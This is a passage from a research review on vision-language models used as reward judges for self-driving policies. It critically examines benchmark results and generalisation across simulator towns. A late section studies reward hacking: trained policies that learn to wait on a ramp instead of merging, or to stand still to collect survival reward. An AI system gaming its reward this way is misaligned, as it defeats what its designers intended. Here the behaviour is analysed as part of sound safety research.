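*DriveReward* states that larger frozen models consistently judge better, but the table only partly supports this. In 15 comparisons between the smaller and larger model of each family, one for each label, the larger model does better in nine, worse in five and equally well in one. The clearest gain is in recognising collisions, where both 2-billion-parameter models are right about 30% of the time and the larger ones about 60%. Judgements about the drivable area hardly change with size.

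Some of the frozen models may do worse than always giving the same answer. About 30% of the paths in the dataset ignore the navigation command, so answering "followed" every time would be right about 70% of the time. If the benchmark has similar proportions, three of the six frozen models fall below that. Legal violations are even rarer in the dataset, so always answering "legal" would be right more often still. A model can therefore score 60% or 70% without providing a useful reward signal.

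The fine-tuned 1-billion-parameter model beats the best frozen result by 16 to 20 percentage points on every yes-or-no judgement, and its error in progress is less than half as large. The legality figure is hard to interpret because another VLM, Qwen3.5-35B, produced the labels. A model that learned Qwen3.5-35B's mistakes would be marked correct for repeating them. This may also be why the small Qwen3.5 models have the best legality scores among the frozen models.

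Despite its high accuracy on these labels, DriveReward is not good at choosing between reasonable plans. In one test, a planner proposed four paths per scene and DriveReward picked one, which raised the average PDMS from 90.3 to 90.5 out of 100. Always picking the best path would have scored 93.0, so DriveReward achieved less than a tenth of the possible gain. Recognising a path that hits a car is evidently easier than ranking four sensible paths, but a policy late in training mostly needs the ranking.

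*DriveReward* also tests whether its fine-tuned reward model, which learned from real recordings, can improve a policy in a simulator it was not trained on. Retraining a policy with this reward on Bench2Drive, a benchmark in the CARLA simulator, raised the success rate from 14.5% to 20.8%. A policy trained on the rule-based score itself reached 25.0%, so the learned reward carried over to the simulator with some loss.

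### Agreement with people

NAVSIM's rules sometimes penalise good driving. In the extended version of its score, EPDMS, a car fails at lane keeping if it stays more than half a metre from the lane centre for over two seconds. *DriveCritic* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that trained human drivers average only 0.87 on this rule in NAVSIM's test split. Many of the low scores came from sensible manoeuvres, such as moving over to pass a stopped vehicle. A reward model that learns from the rules also learns to penalise these manoeuvres.

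Song and colleagues therefore collected pairs of paths, one from the human driver and one from a stored set, and one of the researchers chose the better path in each of 1,166 test pairs. In 663 pairs, lane keeping conflicted with progress, and the researcher chose the human path 92% of the time. In the other 503, the paths differed only in progress, and the researcher chose the slower human path 60% of the time. On these harder pairs, GPT-5 agreed with the researcher 82% of the time when given instructions based on the annotation guideline. This is the best result for a frozen model in these studies. However, the researcher refined the guideline while labelling the test pairs, so the instructions may suit those pairs unusually well.

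Sun, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *DriveJudge*, asked people the simpler question of whether a driver's behaviour was reasonable in the circumstances. They chose recordings in which human driving had scored badly on the rules, and obtained 33,577 labelled two-second windows. People judged the driving unreasonable in 15.3% of these windows, and in 23.3% of the 1,083 windows in the test set.

Their judge is a fine-tuned Qwen model that doesn't give a score itself. It looks at the scene and decides which of seven EPDMS rules apply, and a program then calculates the score from those rules. In simplified form,

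$$S = \frac{\sum_m g_m w_m s_m}{\sum_m g_m w_m}$$

where $s_m$ is the score on rule $m$, $w_m$ is its weight, and $g_m$ is 1 if the rule applies and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a car crosses the lane line to get round roadworks, scoring 0 for lane keeping and 1 on everything else. With equal weights, it gets 6/7, or 0.86, if all the rules apply, and 1 if the model switches lane keeping off.

Sun and colleagues measured agreement on the reasonable-or-not labels with AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen reasonable window scores higher than a randomly chosen unreasonable one. They also tested preferences on 862 of Song and colleagues' pairs.

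| Judge | Driving labels in training | AUC | Preferences matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | No | 0.50 | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.4 (AUC), GPT-5 (preferences) | No | 0.49 | 55.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 | No | 0.57 | 55.5% |
| EPDMS rules | No | 0.58 | 56.5% |
| DriveCritic | Yes | – | 76.3% |
| DriveJudge 2B | Yes | 0.78 | 80.6% |
| DriveJudge 8B | Yes | 0.79 | 82.8% |

The frozen GPT model can't tell reasonable from unreasonable driving in these windows at all. Its accuracy of 76.7% at one threshold is the same as it would get by calling every window reasonable. However, these windows were chosen because they were hard to judge with the rules, and the frozen models would probably do better at distinguishing ordinary driving from a crash.

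The preference results need more caution because Sun and colleagues removed 304 of the original pairs, which they considered ambiguous, and the human driver's path had won all 304. This can be worked out from the score of a metric based on distance from the human path, which always picks that path. It was right on 608 of the remaining pairs (70.5%), whereas the human path had won 912 pairs in the full set. The full set also had exactly 304 progress-only pairs that the slower human path had won. If those are the pairs that were removed, none of the remaining progress-only pairs favours the slower path, and a judge that leans towards caution will score badly. That could explain some of the gap between GPT-5's 55% here and its 82% with the guideline, along with the different instructions.

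### Rewards learned from a simulator's scores

In *IRL-VLA*, Jiang, Gao and colleagues (2025) train a reward network instead of relying on zero-shot judgement. The network predicts eight of NAVSIM's rule scores from camera images and a planned path, and the weighted sum of these predictions is the reward. They call this inverse reinforcement learning, although the network learns from the simulator's scores and doesn't infer a reward from demonstrations. To vary the training data, they include unfinished paths from their planner, between 32 and 8,192 typical human paths, and several starting positions in each scene.

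This removes the need to run the simulator's scoring program during training. It also makes the reward depend on NAVSIM's rules, including the lane-keeping rule that penalises good drivers. Jiang and colleagues report how well the policy drives but not how accurately the network scores paths in new scenes.

The policy's overall score rose from 74.4 to 74.9 out of 100. Its progress score rose from 83.9 to 96.2, but its collision score fell from 98.3 to 96.9. The overall gain depended on how strongly training kept the policy close to human driving. With two other settings, the overall score fell to 73.9 and 73.4. Such a small gain might come from an accurate reward model, since the policy was already good, or from an inaccurate one.

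Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, also uses a model to assess driving. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a Critic that evaluates the Driver and finds areas for improvement, alongside a Simulator for training and testing. All three build on the Waymo Foundation Model, which is very different from using an off-the-shelf general model. Waymo (2026) adds that the system can only scale if safety governance covers driving, simulation and evaluation together. An improvement to the shared model can help all three, but sharing it could also give the Driver and the Critic the same weaknesses. Comparing the Critic's judgments with independent human labels would help find them.

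### What freezing costs and what training costs

The best estimate of what freezing costs comes from using the same model both ways. Sun and colleagues did this with the 2-billion-parameter Qwen model on the reasonable-or-not labels:

| Method | AUC, frozen | AUC, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Model gives a score directly | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Model decides which rules apply | 0.56 | 0.78 |

Freezing the model lowers AUC by about 0.2 with either method, leaving it at or near chance. Having a program handle the geometry helps whether or not the model is frozen, which fits *DriveReward*'s finding that frozen models are poor at judging the edge of the drivable area. Removing the top-down map lowers the frozen model's AUC with rules from 0.56 to 0.52.

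This loss may be smaller for the newest models. None of these driving comparisons include GPT-6 Astra, which scored highest in Memmel and colleagues' robot tests. GPT-5's result with the annotation guideline also suggests that some of the loss occurs because the prompt left out what the annotators wanted, and a longer prompt can include that information without any training.

Training requires labels, and for DriveJudge, people assessed 10,732 stretches of driving. *DriveReward* avoids most of the human work by using NAVSIM's program, but the program needs the exact positions of road users and lane boundaries, which most video lacks. Once a model has learned the basics, it may not need many more labels. Sun and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on preference pairs gave large gains with less than a tenth of the pairs, and much smaller gains after that.

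Training may also narrow the range of scenes a model judges well. *DriveReward* and *DriveJudge* both test their fine-tuned models on new recordings from the collection that supplied the training data, so the new scenes share its cameras and kinds of road. In *DriveJudge*, after training only on 33,577 windows labelled reasonable or not, the 2-billion-parameter model matched 58.8% of preferences on the NAVSIM pairs, compared with 56.4% for the frozen version. Its accuracy reached 80.6% only after further training on about 3,600 NAVSIM pairs. This suggests that the benefit of training may carry over poorly even to a closely related task, though both the recordings and the question had changed, so it isn't clear which one was responsible.

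A better test would compare a model fine-tuned on one dataset with a frozen one, using labelled scenes from another country or simulator. It should also include CLIP with contrasting goals, the frozen reward in VLM-RL. The benchmarks here test generative VLMs, mostly on planned paths. The evidence that CLIP scores driving scenes correctly still consists of Ye and colleagues' plots and Huang and colleagues' few clips.

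## Do the trained policies drive well in unseen towns and traffic?

Most of the evidence that these rewards generalise comes from transfer tests. CLIP doesn't run during these tests, so it can help only through what the policy learned from its rewards in the training town.

### The usual test

Huang and colleagues (2024) trained every policy in CARLA's Town 2, froze it, and tested it on fixed routes in Towns 1, 3, 4 and 5. They also tested the policies in Town 2 with no other cars, with the 20 used in training, and with 40. As before, they used the best checkpoint from each of three training runs per reward. If every town had ten routes, as Town 2 did, each success rate is based on 30 drives by three policies.

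The study doesn't consider traffic lights, so a car could presumably run a red light and still succeed.

These tests compared VLM-RL with its two strongest rivals from Town 2: ChatScene-SAC, which has a hand-built reward, and Revolve, which uses reward code written by a language model. *DriveMind* describes the same tests in the same four towns but reports success rates only for Town 2, so it adds no evidence about new towns.

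### VLM-RL in four new towns

The table shows success rates, with the spread (standard deviation) across the three policies:

| Town | VLM-RL | ChatScene-SAC | Revolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town 2 (training) | 0.93 ± 0.04 | 0.73 ± 0.05 | 0.83 ± 0.24 |
| Town 1 | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 0.67 ± 0.17 | 0.72 ± 0.17 |
| Town 3 | 0.87 ± 0.09 | 0.77 ± 0.12 | 0.53 ± 0.21 |
| Town 4 | 0.70 ± 0.28 | 0.70 ± 0.08 | 0.40 ± 0.08 |
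| Town 5 | 0.87 ± 0.05 | 0.73 ± 0.09 | 0.53 ± 0.09 |

VLM-RL did best in three of the new towns and tied with ChatScene-SAC in Town 4. Over the four towns, it completed about 103 of 120 drives, compared with 86 for ChatScene-SAC and 66 for Revolve. A gap as large as the one between VLM-RL and ChatScene-SAC would occur by chance with a probability of about 0.01 if the drives were independent, but they aren't, because the same three policies made all 120. VLM-RL is clearly ahead of ChatScene-SAC only in Town 1. Its leads in Towns 3 and 5 are three and four drives out of 30, respectively.

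In Town 4, VLM-RL's results depended heavily on the training run. Its average of 0.70 with a spread of 0.28 fits two policies that completed nine routes each and a third that completed three. ChatScene-SAC's figures fit policies that completed six, seven and eight. Someone who trained a single VLM-RL policy could therefore have got one of the best of these six policies or the worst.

VLM-RL's lead is clearest in collision speed, given here in km/h:

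| Town | VLM-RL | ChatScene-SAC | Revolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town 2 (training) | 0.02 ± 0.03 | 1.18 ± 0.46 | 1.53 ± 2.16 |
| Town 1 | 0.03 ± 0.05 | 4.50 ± 2.84 | 4.27 ± 2.00 |
| Town 3 | 1.14 ± 1.54 | 1.60 ± 0.44 | 5.22 ± 0.77 |
| Town 4 | 2.15 ± 1.59 | 6.85 ± 1.92 | 10.0 ± 1.87 |
| Town 5 | 0.46 ± 0.54 | 2.14 ± 1.34 | 5.35 ± 1.95 |

VLM-RL has the lowest collision speed in every town, although it drove fastest, at 22 to 23 km/h in the new towns compared with 17 to 19 km/h for the others. In Town 4, its policies failed as often as ChatScene-SAC's but collided at a third of the speed.

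These averages depend on both how often a car crashes and how fast it is going when it does. Revolve's figures in Town 2 are consistent with two policies scoring zero and a third scoring 4.6 km/h, which suggests that a policy that never crashes is given a collision speed of zero. The study doesn't report collision counts for these tests, so VLM-RL's improvement could come from fewer crashes or from more braking before impact.

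### A new town can be easier

VLM-RL succeeded more often in Town 1 than in the town where it trained. The success rates also hide large differences in route length. Judging by the distances covered, an average route is about 210 metres in Town 2, 570 in Town 1, 400 in Town 3, 350 in Town 5 and 1,600 in Town 4. A car has many more chances to fail on a 1,600-metre route than on a 210-metre one. Dividing the total distance driven by the number of failed drives makes the towns easier to compare:

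| Town | VLM-RL | ChatScene-SAC | Revolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town 2 (training) | 3.0 km | 0.7 km | 1.1 km |
| Town 1 | no failures in 17 km | 1.3 km | 1.6 km |
| Town 3 | 2.8 km | 1.5 km | 0.6 km |
| Town 4 | 4.2 km | 4.7 km | 1.6 km |
| Town 5 | 2.5 km | 1.1 km | 0.6 km |

VLM-RL had its lowest success rate in Town 4, but Town 4 was one of its better towns by distance driven between failures. ChatScene-SAC's cars drove farther between failures in every new town than in Town 2.

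Lighter traffic is probably part of the reason. Each map seems to have 20 other cars, whatever its size. Town 1 has about twice as much road as Town 2, so its traffic is about half as dense. VLM-RL's speeds fit this explanation. It averaged 19.3 km/h in Town 2 with 20 cars and 23.8 km/h with none. In Town 1 it averaged 22.9 km/h, which is closer to its speed on Town 2's empty roads.

A fairer test would use routes of equal length and the same number of cars per kilometre of road. Otherwise, a high success rate in a new town may reflect an easier drive as well as good generalisation.

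### More cars in the same town

The density tests keep the roads the same and change only the traffic. All three methods completed every route when there were no other cars.

| Reward | Speed with 0, 20 and 40 cars | Success with 40 cars | Collision speed with 40 cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLM-RL | 23.8, 19.3, 16.1 km/h | 0.80 ± 0.08 | 0.11 ± 0.10 km/h |
| ChatScene-SAC | 18.0, 17.7, 17.3 km/h | 0.77 ± 0.12 | 2.71 ± 0.65 km/h |
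| Revolve | 18.6, 18.4, 18.3 km/h | 0.73 ± 0.05 | 3.53 ± 0.52 km/h |

With 40 cars, the three policies succeeded on about 24, 23 and 22 of 30 drives, which is no real difference. VLM-RL's success rate was 13 percentage points lower than in its training traffic, while ChatScene-SAC's was 4 points higher. Revolve completed slightly more of each route than VLM-RL, 89% compared with 87%.

VLM-RL's cars drove a third slower on the dense roads than on the empty ones, while the other two methods' cars hardly slowed. VLM-RL's reward should encourage this behaviour, because its target speed falls when the road looks less clear. The behaviour carried over to traffic twice as dense as in training, and it probably explains the low collision speed. A hand-written rule based on the gap ahead might have the same effect, but neither of the other two rewards was built around one.

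### The same towns with pedestrians and bicycles

The group did not get the same good results in its next study. In 2026, Huang and colleagues tested the VLM-RL policies they had retrained in Town 2's busier, mixed traffic in the same four new towns, alongside DriveVLM-RL and ChatScene-PPO.

| Town | ChatScene-PPO | VLM-RL | DriveVLM-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town 2 (training) | 0.40 ± 0.10 | 0.40 ± 0.00 | 0.57 ± 0.15 |
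| Town 1 | 0.30 ± 0.10 | 0.03 ± 0.06 | 0.03 ± 0.06 |
| Town 3 | 0.10 ± 0.00 | 0.07 ± 0.06 | 0.10 ± 0.00 |
| Town 4 | 0.10 ± 0.00 | 0.17 ± 0.06 | 0.07 ± 0.12 |
| Town 5 | 0.07 ± 0.06 | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.03 ± 0.06 |

Across the new towns, ChatScene-PPO averages 14.3%, VLM-RL 6.8% and DriveVLM-RL 5.8%. ChatScene-PPO, which uses the hand-built reward, owes its lead entirely to Town 1. In the other three towns, the methods did about equally badly, completing 8, 7 and 6 drives respectively out of 90 each.

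VLM-RL went from completing all 30 drives in Town 1 in 2024 to just one, and from 26 to none in Town 5. Huang and colleagues attribute the low success rates to the severe change from the training environment. The road layouts can't fully explain the drop, because the 2024 policies coped with the same towns.

The new road users must explain some of the difference, but the policies also seem to be worse at basic driving. In Town 2 without other vehicles, the 2024 version of VLM-RL completed every route. The 2026 version completed 23 of 30 and hit nothing, so its failures must have come from leaving the lane or getting stuck. The spread in the results is consistent with one policy having completed only four of its ten routes.

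Converting the reported rates into drives shows how the cars failed in the four new towns:

| Method | Successes out of 120 | Collisions | Other failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatScene-PPO | 17 | 40 | 63 |
| VLM-RL | 8 | 27 | 85 |
| DriveVLM-RL | 7 | 34 | 79 |

For all three methods, more than half of the drives ended without a success or a collision. Most of these cars probably left their lane. In Town 5, the average drive covered between 54 and 76 metres at 16 to 17 km/h, which takes only 11 to 17 seconds. A car that got stuck would have stood nearly still for 90 seconds, making its average speed far lower. A reward that is better at recognising pedestrians wouldn't fix these failures. Huang and colleagues single out the highway layout of Town 4 and the multi-level roads of Town 5 as especially hard.

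### Fewer crashes or gentler ones?

Huang and colleagues put most weight on collision speed, where DriveVLM-RL has the lowest figure in every new town:

| Town | ChatScene-PPO | VLM-RL | DriveVLM-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town 1 | 4.87 ± 0.48 km/h | 10.64 ± 3.24 km/h | 1.59 ± 0.80 km/h |
| Town 3 | 15.27 ± 4.49 km/h | 18.20 ± 8.46 km/h | 10.97 ± 3.05 km/h |
| Town 4 | 15.20 ± 3.16 km/h | 8.54 ± 4.16 km/h | 3.57 ± 2.45 km/h |
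| Town 5 | 8.02 ± 7.06 km/h | 6.77 ± 11.73 km/h | 3.57 ± 1.50 km/h |

DriveVLM-RL's average over the four towns is 4.9 km/h, compared with about 11 km/h for each of the other methods. The advantage is convincing in Town 1, where its cars also had the fewest collisions, 8 in 30 drives, compared with 12 for VLM-RL and 21 for ChatScene-PPO.

Elsewhere, DriveVLM-RL crashed at least as often as the others. It had 13 collisions in Town 3, compared with 7 for VLM-RL and 9 for ChatScene-PPO. In Town 5, VLM-RL's collision speed comes from a single crash at about 20 km/h, and its two other policies are counted as zero. DriveVLM-RL crashed five times there at lower speeds, but it is hard to call that safer without knowing what the cars hit.

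Over all four towns, each method collided about once every 0.6 to 0.7 km. DriveVLM-RL's policies therefore seem to have learned to slow down before an impact, but this didn't make impacts rarer in unfamiliar places.

The method does better when only the traffic changes. Each cell shows successes and then collisions, out of 30 drives in Town 2:

| Other vehicles | ChatScene-PPO | VLM-RL | DriveVLM-RL |
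|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27, 3 | 23, 0 | 21, 0 |
| 20 | 12, 18 | 12, 3 | 17, 6 |
| 40 | 6, 24 | 8, 15 | 10, 9 |

On empty roads, DriveVLM-RL had the fewest successes. In the densest traffic it had the most, but 10 successes against 8 or 6 is too small a difference to show that it is better. There is strong evidence that it collides less than ChatScene-PPO, and weaker evidence that it collides less than VLM-RL, since a gap of 9 collisions against 15 would occur by chance with a probability of about 0.2. DriveVLM-RL's cars were the slowest in dense traffic, at 10.7 km/h, but they covered more distance than the others before their drives ended.

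### What carries over, the reward or the map?

Huang and colleagues concluded from the 2024 results that their reward captures fundamental driving principles rather than overfitting to one environment. The policy's inputs could explain those results more simply.

The simulator labels the policy's top-down picture, so the picture contains no shadows, building fronts or asphalt texture. The route points are positions relative to the car, and in the 2026 study they cover the next 30 metres. A right turn in Town 5 therefore produces nearly the same numbers as one in Town 2, and the policy doesn't need to work out where the road goes.

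If these inputs explain most of the transfer, policies trained on other rewards should transfer too. The table compares each method's success rate in Town 2 with its average in the four new towns:

| Method | Town 2 | New towns | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatScene-SAC, 2024 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 98% |
| VLM-RL, 2024 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 92% |
| Revolve, 2024 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 66% |
| ChatScene-PPO, 2026 | 0.40 | 0.14 | 36% |
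| VLM-RL, 2026 | 0.40 | 0.07 | 17% |
| DriveVLM-RL, 2026 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 10% |

In both studies, policies trained with the hand-built reward kept the largest share of their success in unseen conditions. In 2024, VLM-RL drove better than ChatScene-SAC in new towns, but its lead was 14 percentage points there, down from 20 in Town 2. This is evidence that VLM-RL learned a better policy overall, not that it generalised better.

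Revolve's policies had the same inputs but lost a third of their success, so the reward used in training also affects how well a policy transfers. The comparison doesn't show that a reward from a frozen model has a special advantage over one written by hand.

### The missing control

VLM-RL's reward also differs from its competitors' in ways unrelated to CLIP. Its vehicle-state terms may produce tidier steering than ChatScene-SAC's weighted sum does, which should help in any town.

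Training policies with those terms and a fixed target speed would distinguish between the two explanations. If their success rate fell more in new towns than VLM-RL's did, CLIP would account for some of the transfer.

None of the ablations in these studies removes the frozen model's contribution entirely. The 2024 study never removes both sentences, and the 2026 study removes only the vehicle-state terms. The version of *DriveMind* without the CLIP score kept the small bonus for the predicted next picture, which also depends on CLIP. The ablation results also cover only Town 2, so they can't show what a frozen model contributes in other towns.

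### A similar reward written by hand

*VILTA* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest substitute for the missing control. It uses a frozen VLM to make the traffic harder rather than to compute the reward. During training, a program picks the nearest vehicle within a set radius of the agent's car and assigns it a dangerous manoeuvre, such as braking suddenly or cutting in. Gemini 2.5 Flash edits the vehicle's planned path to produce that manoeuvre, and a further step smooths the path so that a real car could follow it. Training alternates between this traffic and ordinary traffic.

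The reward is hand-written:

$$R = \alpha R_{\text{style}} + \beta R_{\text{follow}} - \gamma P_{\text{safety}}$$

The style term follows VLM-RL's product of speed, lane position, heading and steadiness, except that the target speed is a range fixed in advance. No model scores a picture. The safety term is a penalty. The following term depends on the distance $d$ to the car in front:

$$R_{\text{follow}} = \begin{cases} \text{clip}\left(\dfrac{d - d_{\text{danger}}}{d_{\text{opt}} - d_{\text{danger}}},\, 0,\, 1\right) & d \le d_{\text{opt}} \\[2ex] \dfrac{d_{\text{opt}}}{d} & d > d_{\text{opt}} \end{cases}$$

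Here $d_{\text{danger}}$ is a distance that is always too short, and $d_{\text{opt}}$ is the best following distance at the car's current speed. If these are 5 and 15 metres, the term is 0.5 at a gap of 10 metres, 1 at 15 metres and 0.5 again at 30 metres. It encourages the car to keep its distance without falling far behind. CLIP's target speed in VLM-RL has roughly the same purpose.

Chen and colleagues gave their policy the same kinds of input as VLM-RL's policy, trained it in Town 2, and tested it in Towns 1, 2 and 3. The results are averages over three seeds. Route completion here is the share of planned routes that the car covered.

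| Test | Route completion, VLM-RL | Route completion, VILTA | Crash rate, VLM-RL | Crash rate, VILTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town 1, ordinary traffic | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Town 2, ordinary traffic | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| Town 3, ordinary traffic | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| Town 1, dangerous traffic | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| Town 2, dangerous traffic | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
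| Town 3, dangerous traffic | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

VILTA's policy, trained with a hand-written reward, covered more of its routes than VLM-RL's in every test and crashed less often in all but one. The differences are small in ordinary traffic. If each policy drove ten routes per town, VILTA's crashed in 11 of 60 drives in the two new towns and VLM-RL's in 16, a gap that could easily be chance. VILTA's lead is larger in dangerous traffic, but its policy was trained against vehicles of that kind.

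VILTA changes both the reward and the training traffic, so its results don't show which change helped. Training in dangerous traffic doesn't guarantee a better policy, since CAT also trains against generated hazards and crashed more often than VLM-RL in four of the six tests. The comparison does show that a policy trained without a frozen model in its reward can transfer between these towns at least as well as VLM-RL's.

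Chen and colleagues also tested VLM-RL independently. In Town 1, its policies had a perfect record in Huang and colleagues' tests but crashed in 20% of drives in Chen and colleagues' tests with ordinary traffic. The choice of checkpoint may explain part of this difference. Chen and colleagues tested the final policy from each training run, while Huang and colleagues picked the best checkpoint, which tends to make a method whose performance fluctuates during training look more reliable than it is.

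### Training again with the same sentences

Retraining the policies in new scenes would be a more relevant test of the claim about frozen models, because CLIP would then have to score those scenes. The 2026 version of VLM-RL comes close to this test. Huang and colleagues kept the same two sentences, which describe a clear road and two collided cars, and trained new policies among road users that neither sentence mentions.

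In Town 2, these policies crashed far less often than ChatScene-PPO's but completed no more drives. They had few collisions in mixed traffic even though their reward's wording mentioned only cars. The town was the same as before, so CLIP was scoring familiar streets with new road users.

A stricter test would be to train in Town 4 or 5 with the same sentences and the same two limits that turn CLIP's score into a target speed. Huang and colleagues chose those limits for experiments in Town 2, and a wide highway may shift all the scores up or down. If each town needed new limits, the reward would require local tuning, just as a hand-built formula does.

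### On real roads

Two of these studies use real images, but neither has a trained policy drive a real car.

Huang and colleagues applied DriveVLM-RL's reward to a recording from a full-size vehicle passing a stationary obstacle. The combined score was positive while the road was clear, turned negative as the car neared the obstacle, and recovered once the car had passed it. They computed the scores afterwards, so the scores had no effect on the driving. They present this as evidence that the reward generalises beyond the simulator, but it is one recording of an easy case. It also isn't clear why the gate opened, since stationary objects aren't on the detector's list.

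*DriveMind* tested its policy on dash-cam images by having it choose one action for each still frame. The action had no effect on the next frame, which came from a different scene. A policy that steers slightly too far left in every frame would look almost normal in this test but would leave its lane within seconds on a road.

A real car would also have to build the top-down view from its cameras and other sensors, with errors that the simulator's labels don't have. The quality of this view matters even in simulation. In the 2024 study, switching to CARLA's built-in top-down camera lowered VLM-RL's success rate more than moving from Town 2 to the average new town did.

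## What goes wrong when a policy is optimised against such a reward?

During training, the reward model scores scenes from the policy's own driving, not scenes chosen by researchers as in a scoring test, and the learning algorithm pushes the policy towards the scenes with the highest scores. If the model overrates some kind of scene, the policy will tend to drive into scenes of that kind. A reward model that ranks almost every ordinary scene correctly can therefore still produce a policy that drives badly.

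Searching for high-scoring scenes magnifies the effect of scoring errors. Suppose all scenes are equally good, and each score has a random error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.02. A scene picked at random is not overrated on average, but the highest-scoring of 100 scenes is overrated by about 0.05, and the highest-scoring of a million by about 0.10. These numbers are only illustrative, because real scenes resemble each other and a car can't reach all of them. But VLM-RL's policies train for a million steps, and the usable range of its CLIP score is only 0.03 wide, which is smaller than either of these errors.

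Freezing the model makes this worse in one way, because a frozen CLIP model always gives the same picture the same score. A scene it overrates stays overrated throughout training, whereas the errors would average out if the scene scored too high on some visits and too low on others.

### A car that never merges

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) studies reward hacking, in which a policy earns more reward by exploiting a gap between the reward and what its designers wanted. In the paper's terms, the proxy reward is the one used in training, and the true reward is the one the designers care about.

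One experiment simulates cars joining a highway from a ramp. A standard model of human driving controls most of the cars, and the trained policy sets the acceleration of the rest. The true objective is a short average commute, but the policy is trained on a proxy, the average speed of all the cars. Small policy networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly, while larger networks learned to stop on the ramp and never merge.

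An invented example shows why this earns a higher reward. Suppose 20 cars each travel 1 km. If one of them merges and everyone slows to 18 metres per second, the average speed is 18 and the average trip takes 56 seconds. If that car waits on the ramp, the other 19 can drive at 20 metres per second, so the average speed rises to 19. But if the waiting car takes ten minutes to arrive, the average trip lengthens to 78 seconds.

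Pan and colleagues built nine flawed rewards in four simulators, covering traffic, a pandemic, blood glucose and an Atari game. In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell as policies became more capable, and in four of those it dropped suddenly at a certain level of capability. Good results with a small policy network are therefore weak evidence that a reward is safe to use with a larger one.

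The correlation between proxy and true reward was negative in the merging experiment, so a simple correlation check would have caught that fault. But policies also hacked proxies that had a clear positive correlation with the true reward. The correlation was lower for trained policies than for policies early in training, so testing a proxy on early policies can make it look better than it is.

None of these rewards came from a pretrained model. Rocamonde and colleagues left it to future work to study how well CLIP rewards hold up under optimisation. Baumli and colleagues saw no sign of reward hacking in their agents trained with CLIP rewards, but it might have appeared in a longer run or with a more capable policy.

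The clearest driving example of a policy exploiting its reward is probably in CARLA, where cars trained on similarity rewards alone stood still and collected reward for surviving. Leaving the lane in an unfamiliar town is a different kind of failure, because CLIP isn't running during the test and the car gains nothing by failing.

### What the sentences leave out

Huang and colleagues found a fault of this kind in VLM-RL's score. When the car drove off the road, its similarity to the clear-road sentence and its similarity to the collision sentence both fell, so the difference between the two similarities barely changed. The researchers explain that both sentences are mainly about collisions and neither mentions the edge of the road.

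Suppose the clear-road cosine falls from 0.23 to 0.19 as the car drives onto the grass, and the collision cosine falls from 0.25 to 0.21. The score is −0.01 both before and after, which gives a target speed of two-thirds of the maximum. CLIP's part of the reward therefore does not penalise the car for continuing across the grass at the same speed. The hand-written lane term and the rule that ends an episode when the car is 3 metres from the lane centre discourage this instead.

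A better CLIP model wouldn't necessarily fix this, because a car alone on the grass doesn't look like a collision. Rocamonde and colleagues warn that a reward will be wrong if the description leaves out part of what people intend, and that this risk grows with the complexity of the task. They suggest using a model that can first discuss the task with its user. Driving is hard to describe fully because people take so much of it for granted. VLM-RL's two sentences, for example, don't mention pedestrians, red lights or driving on the wrong side of the road.

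### False rewards and missed rewards

A reward model can reward something it shouldn't (a false positive) or fail to reward a success (a false negative). Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), a different group from VLM-RL's, argue in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* that false positives do more damage. They tested this in Montezuma's Revenge, Minigrid and Crafter, three games that give very little reward of their own.

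An expert's walkthrough split each game into written instructions, and a VLM gave extra reward when play matched the current instruction. One version scored the current frame, and the other scored changes over time. The researchers first fine-tuned the VLMs on recordings of expert play, so these rewards aren't zero-shot. For comparison, they used a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations, which uses no instructions.

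| Added reward | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Novelty bonus | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| VLM, current frame | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| VLM, changes over time | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |

Agents trained with either VLM reward did no better in any of the games than agents given no added reward, and did clearly worse in Minigrid and Crafter. This may be because the agents were rewarded for mistakes. A map of where they earned reward shows that in Montezuma's Revenge, where the agent has to fetch a key and leave the room, it received reward even for falling off cliffs.

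The researchers also altered matching pairs of recorded play and instruction so that they no longer matched, by playing the recording backwards, putting "do not" in front of the instruction, swapping the order of two tasks or removing one of them. The models still gave the altered pairs high scores.

The result for "do not" matters for VLM-RL because its positive sentence is "the road is clear with no car accidents". If CLIP largely ignores the "no", a picture of an accident will partly match this sentence. That might be why the clear-road cosine hardly fell in the side collision that Huang and colleagues recorded. Scoring the same frames with "the road is clear" would be an easy check.

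Huang, Liu and colleagues compared the effects of missing and false rewards, starting from a perfect reward for reaching each subgoal. In one version, they removed the reward from a percentage of the rewarded places. In the other, they kept every correct reward and added a one-off false reward of 0.1 on the same percentage of the map. The false rewards hurt performance more than the missing ones.

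The comparison between false and missed rewards isn't quite even. Suppose a map has 1,000 locations and five subgoals worth 1 point each. False rewards on 10% of the map add 10 points in total, while removing 10% of the correct rewards subtracts half a point on average. The researchers also acknowledge that long games with sparse rewards may exaggerate the harm. Still, the result fits the view in robotics that false successes are worse than missed ones.

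A driving reward model that misses a hazard in effect produces a false positive, because it gives a high reward to a scene that deserves a low one. Such a model may therefore do more harm than one that sometimes slows the car unnecessarily.

### Wording, camera and weather

Choices that seem minor can have large effects, as textures and camera angle did for Rocamonde and colleagues' kneeling robot, and as the choice of sentence did for Ye and colleagues' policies.

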